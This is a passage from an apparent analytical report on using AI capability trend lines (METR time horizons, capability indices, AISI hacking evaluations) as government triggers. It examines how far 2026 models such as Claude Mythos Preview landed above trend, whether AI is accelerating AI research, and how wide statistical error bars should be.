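| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 2.7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 4.1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 4.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 | 16 |

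The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to five and a half times the estimate. The suite had many tasks of one to eight hours, which showed that the model was at least fairly good, but the upper end is high because almost no tasks were hard enough to show where it started to fail. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the suite. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

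On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon grows from 12 to 16 hours in less than two months, so METR was within two months of the limit in February.

These intervals show how much a horizon could change if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. A trigger depends on how a new model compares with the older models on the trend line. These models mostly attempt the same tasks, so they share part of this error. Unusually easy four-hour tasks, for example, would make every model that could attempt them look better. The widths in the table are therefore a fair guide to the uncertainty about a horizon in hours, but they somewhat overstate the uncertainty about whether one model is better than another.

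### Reasonable analyses that disagree about one model

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR reanalysed the data for Opus 4.6 using many alternative methods. The alternatives below are all defensible except the change to the short tasks, which is only a thought experiment. The last column expresses the reduction in months, assuming one doubling every 131 days.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Reduction in months |
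|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | 1.8 |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 2.2 |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.8 |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 3.2 |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.0 |

Every result is inside the published interval, though the last is barely above its lower end. All of them are below the published estimate of 12 hours, so that estimate was probably too high.

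The change to the short tasks had the strangest effect. It turned failures into successes, yet it lowered the 50% horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. The formula treats such failures as almost impossible for a strong model, so they flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. A developer that fixed its model's careless mistakes could thus lower the number that a trigger is based on. METR (2026) had acknowledged in a January note that a curve with only two constants cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately.

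Using one slope for all models solves most of this. METR compared methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the single-slope version had the smallest errors. It also gave Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter.

Removing the public tasks, which are about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10% but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. A handful of tasks about optimising machine learning systems caused nearly all of that reduction. On one of them the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on another from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Whether or not they are, these few tasks moved Opus 4.6 about three months further along the trend.

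The noise correction adjusts for errors in the human times assigned to tasks. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that solve them. To correct for this, METR simulates extra noise, measures how much it raises the horizon, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out reductions in the horizon anywhere from 0% to 60%.

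### Why the slope holds up better

ErnestScribbler also studied the human times and corrected for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR had ignored. These people would have needed longer than those who succeeded, so counting them raises the estimated task lengths and therefore models' horizons. But METR's noise correction lowers the horizons of the most capable models, so it is unclear whether the published number is too high or too low.

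ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals around horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in either case.

If all human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, all horizons would be too short by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this would lower the trend line by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. The error would also barely affect a trigger based on the gap between a new model and the line, because both would be too low by the same amount. It would affect a rule with a fixed limit, such as notifying at 40 hours.

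Errors in recorded task times change the slope of the trend if they grow with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. If METR assigned tasks this way, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

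Nguyen and Fithian looked for another kind of distortion, a change in how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. They used TH1.1 results for 26 models and replaced METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve f, shared by all models:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard whatever their length. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress.

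The new estimates predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope method on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope method did better than METR's published method on 11 of them. The gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

A flat stretch in the curve of task difficulty against human time can produce false surprises, because a slightly better model could cross it in one release and appear a year ahead of trend. A steep stretch would do the opposite and make a large gain in ability look like a small gain in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch far below today's frontier, but they see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow a straight line, so the next flat or steep stretch could lie among them. A regulator could look for both by plotting the curve again whenever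 the task suite changes, as they recommend.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, α, were almost identical to METR's published horizons once rescaled, and matched them more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability but only a loose measure of task length in hours. That is enough for a trend line, though the horizons lose some of the plain meaning that made them attractive.

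### Exponential, faster or slower

A straight line on the logarithmic chart assumes a constant doubling time, which means exponential growth. METR found that exponential growth fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. Later data have made it harder to choose between growth curves. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the TH1.1 results, using a method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The four curves are similar for past models and predict held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

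Such a disagreement grows over time. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours today. If it doubles every 4.3 months, it will reach 32 hours after six months and about 570 after two years. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it will reach 33 hours after six months and about 2,600 after two years. No test could tell the six-month figures apart. The choice of assumption would hardly affect a trigger that compared new models with a line fitted a few months earlier, but it would matter for one that relied on a line written into a treaty and left unchanged for two years.

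*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that measuring horizons at a fixed success rate understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI that matched human experts on month-long projects might still succeed on fewer than half of them, and its 50% horizon would be below a month. Measuring against the human success rate at each task length gives a faster trend. But human failure rates on long tasks are even less well known than how long people take, and the post acknowledges that the resulting horizons are quite sensitive to those rates.

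*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's original data and concludes that a plateau is plausible. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. METR's rising estimates also count against a plateau. They went from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and then to about a working week on the new suite.

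### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, unlike most work. METR accepts much of this criticism. Its human experts start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result instead of using the automatic test. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

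METR also points to follow-up work in which time horizons in other fields grew exponentially, though at very different levels. A critic argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them, so the critic said that agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video-understanding tasks, where human time and AI success were only weakly related.

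Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between METR-style time horizons and horizons on the companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their staff's work with METR-style horizons that he reconstructs from ECI scores. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, he gets a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

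These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. They compare company data with an extrapolation, and no METR measurement on its own suite supports 26.7 hours at 80% success. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to vague or impossible tasks, which METR removes from its suite. If more than a fifth of employees' short requests are like this, even a perfect model cannot have a long 80% horizon.

A trend baseline would still work if the gap were large but constant, because a gain that came early on METR's tasks would also come early in real work. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If he is right, a model could be well ahead of METR's trend and change little in practice. A widening gap would matter less for a skill such as hacking into a computer system, where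 success is as easy to check in the real world as in a test.

METR has begun to measure work that is harder to check. In its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI for its researchers to judge, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it for models a year earlier.

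A doubling time cannot be calculated from ratings such as "borderline above the bar." Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, a trigger based on time horizons can cover only abilities that a program can check, where Epoch AI found progress accelerating. A sudden gain in research judgment, which matters a great deal for automating AI research, could happen without changing the trend line at all.

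### Locating one model on the line

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a useful backtest because she explained how she made it. The model with the longest measured horizon at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that the recent trend was faster, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. About five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, already half her year-end median. In March she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

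The doubling time of 131 days would have given a more accurate forecast than either guess. Starting from Opus 4.5, it gives a time horizon of about 34 hours in late November 2026 and about 41 at the end of the year. METR's November figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, is close, although the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed. Extrapolation worked if the forecaster started the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019.

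It is much harder to tell whether Opus 4.6 was a surprise. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and in that time the 131-day trend would have raised the horizon from 4.9 hours to 7.3. METR measured 12 hours, which puts the model about three months ahead of the trend. If the doubling time is anywhere in its interval of 107 to 161 days, the lead is between two and four months. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 is anywhere in its interval, the model could be from two months behind the trend to almost 14 months ahead.

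The slope of the trend is thus much better known than any one model's position relative to it, and a trigger depends on that position. Using the private tasks alone would have put Opus 4.6 almost exactly on the trend, at 7.2 hours. If a government had set its trigger at three months ahead of the trend, whether it was notified would have depended on which tasks METR kept in its suite.

Some models had no measured time horizon to compare with the trend line. METR chooses which models to measure and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the chart as having ended with Claude Mythos in May, and METR's next suite came out in November. During those six months anyone could still extend the trend line, but METR's chart had no new models to compare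 with it.

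## What happened when models landed above the trend in 2026?

Two models that came out in April 2026 beat trend lines that forecasters had fitted only months before. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Analysts compared Mythos Preview with at least five baselines, and its lead over them ranged from about one month to about seven.

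Two of the baselines track hacking ability. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, and Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking tests into an index. The others are more general. Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report it published with the model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports an outside estimate of the model's score on the public ECI. AISI also calculated how the model changed the trend in METR's software time horizons.

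| Measure | Baseline | Gap for Mythos Preview | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking time horizon, 80% success | Doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 | Far above the line, by an amount the tests could not measure | No useful upper limit |
| METR's software time horizon, 80% success | Doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024 | Above the line, by enough to shorten the doubling time to 4.0 months | None given for the gap |
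| Epoch AI's hacking index | Straight line since early 2025 | 7 months ahead | 3 to 13 months (90% interval) |
| Anthropic's general index | Straight line through Anthropic's own models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 points, or about 5 months ahead | Large, and not given in months |
| Public ECI, outside estimate | Straight line through record-setting reasoning models | About 1.5 points, or a little over a month ahead | None given; the score is probably slightly too high |

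The last two leads in months come from dividing the gap above the trend line by the line's slope. Anthropic's index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so a gap of 5.8 points is about five months. On the public index, the line stood at about 159.5 in early April and was rising by 14 points a year, so the outside estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview was about one month ahead.

### Hacking tasks that became too easy

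AISI's horizons work like METR's, but the tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed security experts on over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. Every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per exercise, which keeps results comparable over time. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

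In February 2026, before Mythos Preview arrived, AISI revised its doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which moved the baseline a lot. If the two curves had agreed in November 2025, a model exactly on the faster curve in April 2026 would have been 3.5 months ahead of the slower one.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is good evidence for the slope, but the range is not a prediction interval, so it doesn't show how far above the curve an ordinary new model might land.

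Mythos Preview then solved all six exercises that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The longest exercise takes 12 hours, so AISI had a more extreme form of the problem METR had with Opus 4.6. If a model never fails a long exercise, no random resample of the results can contain such a failure, and very long horizons fit the data about as well as moderately long ones.

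If Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was on the February curve, the expected horizon in early April was roughly 40 minutes. Mythos Preview was reliably solving exercises at least 12 times as long. Taken literally, that put it about 17 months ahead of the trend. But a horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the exercises, and only six of them are that long, so harder or easier long exercises could have changed the result a great deal.

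The token limit probably also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it holds back the newest models most, which make the best use of extra tokens. AISI cannot calculate horizons without the limit, because success rates are then too high.

AISI's two cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small, undefended company networks, separated the models most clearly. Models could use up to 100 million tokens on them. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The later version was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Two ranges are too few for a trend line, so these results had no baseline.

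### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI could estimate how far ahead of the trend the models were because it combined many tests, some harder than AISI's exercises. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend line and GPT-5.5 about three, with a 90% interval of one to five months for GPT-5.5. Both models' intervals exclude zero, so both were probably above the line. Like AISI's range, though, these are not prediction intervals.

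Epoch AI's chart has two points for Mythos Preview. One is an early checkpoint, saved during development, which scored very close to GPT-5.5. The other is the version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, which was much stronger. The difference between them was about four months of progress at the old rate. Some testers had tried only the early version, so people who said that the two companies' models were level were right about that version.

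A model's name is therefore not enough to place it on a trend line. AISI also notes from its own results that its estimate of the frontier can change with a later version of a model, without any new release. A rule that checks a model only once, before its developer has finished training it, could leave it permanently recorded as nearly on trend.

The size of the lead also depended on the choice of tests. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials of each. It scored 83% on CyberGym, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI suspects that this test is also essentially saturated. Neither test could measure how far ahead the model was. Much of its lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's own test on smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain).

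ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it awards credit for each of 16 steps towards full control. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from that software, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and a model scores only if it gains full control. ExploitGym estimates that full control is possible for 60–70% of its flaws. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% and found that its results did not depend on the exact figure. Both tests were new, and an analyst with only the older tests in early April would have found it hard to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

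The seven-month lead also covers only part of hacking. Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and no unsaturated test measures how well models do that. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported, which were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and older models could have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale. In curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. On the public evidence, Mythos Preview was unexpectedly good at exploiting flaws but possibly not at finding them.

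### Where the bend starts

Anthropic's index, the AECI, applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few tests link the internal results to other developers' models, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. The trend includes only Anthropic models that set a new record.

Anthropic then calculates a slope ratio to detect acceleration. It picks a past model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

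With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the index's growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The slope before the bend is nearly the same in both cases, but the slope after it is more than twice as steep with the later bend, because the second window fits the same jump into only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

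A short window also magnifies measurement error. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, the later slope would be too steep by about 12 points a year when measured over two months, and by about five when measured over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5. That would add about 0.8 to the ratio in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

Mythos Preview's score was uncertain. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the tests each time, and describes the model's error bars as quite large. Most of the tests were too easy for the model, and a different reasonable selection could have made it look stronger or weaker. Anthropic also repeated the analysis as it would have looked on each past release date, to check whether every new model seems to bend the trend when it first appears. This check is worth copying because it tests whether the method would have raised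 false alarms about earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, a cheaper model. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line through the earlier models, less than a month ahead and within the line's error bars. Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and the trend includes only models that set a record. Such a trend can show a jump but not a later return to the old line.

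### The same scores against another line

The outside estimate that Todd reports is a conversion of Anthropic's own scores to the scale of the public index, not a separate measurement. It puts Mythos Preview roughly on trend, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed its scale using a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI had.

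The two indices disagree largely because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while the public trend line runs through the best model from any developer. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so a big step for the company could leave it roughly level with the world's best. Todd suggests that the indices disagree because Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks and Epoch AI's leans more on mathematics, but that can't be the main reason if both verdicts come from the same scores.

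Both comparisons are useful to a government. A model far ahead of its developer's own trend line is a sign that something changed at that company, and one far ahead of the world's trend line has an ability that nobody else was expecting yet.

### Four possible causes

Todd offered several explanations that spring. Mythos Preview could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors. The company could have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring later progress forward without making it faster. Models could have started to learn general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster trend would last. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought catching up (or a fluke) and extra compute were the most plausible, and looked to the next one or two big releases for evidence.

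The most detailed later evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

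These figures cover tests with clear instructions and clear answers, and METR says their link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated. The assessment is still valuable because most details about the technology and its risks have come from the AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

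The redactions limit what outsiders can check. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing all of it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

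### A larger model

Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier top models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7, a smaller Anthropic model from the same month, fits this explanation because it was back on the trend line. A June result also fits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

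If a one-off increase in size fully explained the jump, Anthropic's later models would lie on a higher line parallel to the old one. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support this explanation. But METR's chart also included several unreleased models, and with those the explanation fails, because scores kept climbing faster than the old rate after the jump.

A jump could still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. These fits are rough because they start from a published chart and the error bars are very wide.

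METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But dprkay points out that training compute could have grown at its usual rate while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 used less than the trend implied. Mythos Preview would then look like a jump by comparison.

### Catching up with OpenAI

Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened that year, nostalgebraist (2024) argued after METR's assessment came out that this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public ECI. On this reading, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did at least a year after OpenAI.

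METR's own figures give this some support. When its analysts included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do.

The autumn models also put the world's best score close to what one would expect from catching up. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the top scores on the public ECI in late October were 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, leaving three companies within three points of one another. The trend line stood at about 166.3 when Opus 5.5's system card came out in late September, so the model was a little over two months ahead, well inside the prediction interval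 of about five months.

Anthropic catching up to OpenAI explains the hacking results less well. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of every other developer's model on Epoch AI's hacking index, and catching up alone would not produce a lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also above the trend line, which Anthropic catching up would not explain.

### A faster trend

The hacking index is the clearest test of whether the surprise lasted. Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, seven months ahead of the old trend line, which would not have reached 165 until early November. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported scores of 171 for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The old line was still below 165 then, so the best models were at least six points above it.

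Judging by the scores and leads of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the old trend line rose by roughly ten points a year, so six points is about seven months of progress at that rate. Half a year after Mythos Preview, the frontier was about as far ahead of the old trend as it had been in April. This calculation combines leads from June with scores from October, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Even so, if Mythos Preview had been only an outlier, later models would have been closer to the old line.

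The same numbers provide little evidence of a steeper slope. Scores rose from 165 to 171 in about six months, a rate of roughly 12 points a year compared with about ten before, and that difference is well within the uncertainty in the scores. The simplest description of the hacking results is a lasting step up in April, followed by growth at about the old rate.

For software tasks, the slope also changed only modestly. METR's new suite of longer tasks gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data without Mythos Preview. These figures come from different suites, so they are evidence of a small acceleration at most.

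On Anthropic's own index, by contrast, the slope itself roughly doubled. The trend line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, almost the same as the 28.8 that Anthropic calculated in April with the bend at Opus 4.5. These results are compatible if one company sped up a lot while the frontier as a whole sped up a little. This difference cannot last long, because a company whose slope stays twice as steep as everyone else's will soon set every record, and the frontier will then follow its slope.

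In dprkay's charts, the larger Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, faster than the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes is temporary. Smaller models may have been catching up by learning from the outputs of Mythos. But Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line, so this is only a partial explanation.

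### AI speeding up its own development

In April Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the bend. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that those gains came without significant help from the models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. It added that a slope leading up to Mythos Preview could show the effect of earlier models but not of Mythos Preview itself, which had not yet contributed to a successor. When Anthropic checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed.

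Anthropic's staff did report being about four times as productive on average as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Others doubted the survey itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold speedup as one that is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and finds that very unlikely. Todd cites Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

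More evidence of uplift had appeared by summer. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

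METR went much further, guessing that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it called the figure substantially uncertain. It also said that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. METR's assessment is compatible with Anthropic's April account, because people could have made the advances behind Mythos Preview and AI could have driven much of the progress after it.

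Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how large the uplift would have to be. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let s be the share of normal progress that algorithms provide and m the factor by which they speed up:

s × m + (1 − s) = 2

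If s is one half, m is 3, and if s is two thirds, m is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for m to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so the necessary uplift is m squared, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra puts the uplift needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

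Cotra's formula requires much less uplift than Anthropic's April estimate. Four times the labour would double algorithmic progress and multiply total progress by 1.5 to 1.7, and doubling total progress would take far less than 40 times the labour. Neither side has published data that would settle which model of research is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

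The outcome matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it might do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The index gives an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show on its own whether the company is above or below 2.

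### What was knowable in April

By the end of April, AISI had evidence that one model had completed all of AISI's hacking exercises and that a second developer's model had come very close in the same month. This showed that hacking ability was well ahead of the February trend, but not by how much. Epoch AI published an estimate of the lead on 11 June, with the help of tests that became available only after the first comparisons of the two models.

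The slope ratios were easy to misread. A forecaster in April who took 4.3 as the new pace and applied it to METR's doubling time of 4.2 months would have predicted one doubling a month. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, the horizon would have passed 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, by November. METR's actual figure in November was about one working week. The ratio of 1.86 was very close to METR's later estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. In April there was a reason to prefer 1.86 to 4.3, because it covered a longer window, but both lines ended at the same uncertain score.

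Forecasters who ignored the bend also did badly. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The Opus 5.5 system card, published six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

Only the autumn models showed that the lead in hacking would last. The evidence that Anthropic's general progress had become faster, and had not just jumped once, came only from unreleased models, and outsiders saw those models' scores only because Anthropic let METR publish them. Seven months after Mythos Preview came out, public scores alone could still support either a single jump or a steeper trend. The share of the acceleration due to AI is still a judgement by METR's staff, and Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence behind it.

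## How wide should the error bars of a trigger be?

Because about half of all models land above their trend baseline, a trigger needs a bar some number of months above that baseline. If the bar is too low, governments get false alarms about ordinary models, and if it is too high, they miss real jumps. No bar avoids both errors, but a government can estimate how often each will happen before choosing a bar.

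The Shewhart control charts of 1931 raise an alarm when a measurement exceeds its expected value by more than a chosen number of standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a random departure from the average). *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues, 2023) traces today's disease alarms to these charts.

### The prediction interval for a fitted line

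For a straight line fitted to n earlier models, Penn State gives the range in which the next model should fall:

ŷ ± t × √(MSE × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²))

Here ŷ is the line's value at x, the new model's release date. MSE, the mean square error, is the sum of the squared gaps between the earlier models and the line, divided by n − 2. Its square root is roughly how far a model usually lies from the line. The multiplier t depends on how rarely an ordinary model should fall outside the range. It is larger when n is small, because a few models give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

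The 1 in the bracket accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, which more data cannot reduce. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the time between the new model's release and x̄, the average release date of the earlier models.

Suppose the 13 record-setting reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were evenly spaced over the 21 months to June 2026, and a new model came out five months later. The bracket is 1 + 0.08 + 0.43, or 1.51. The earlier models usually lie about one month from the line. If one ordinary model in 20 should exceed the bar, t is 1.80 with 13 models, so the bar is 1.80 × 1 × √1.51, or 2.2 months ahead of trend.

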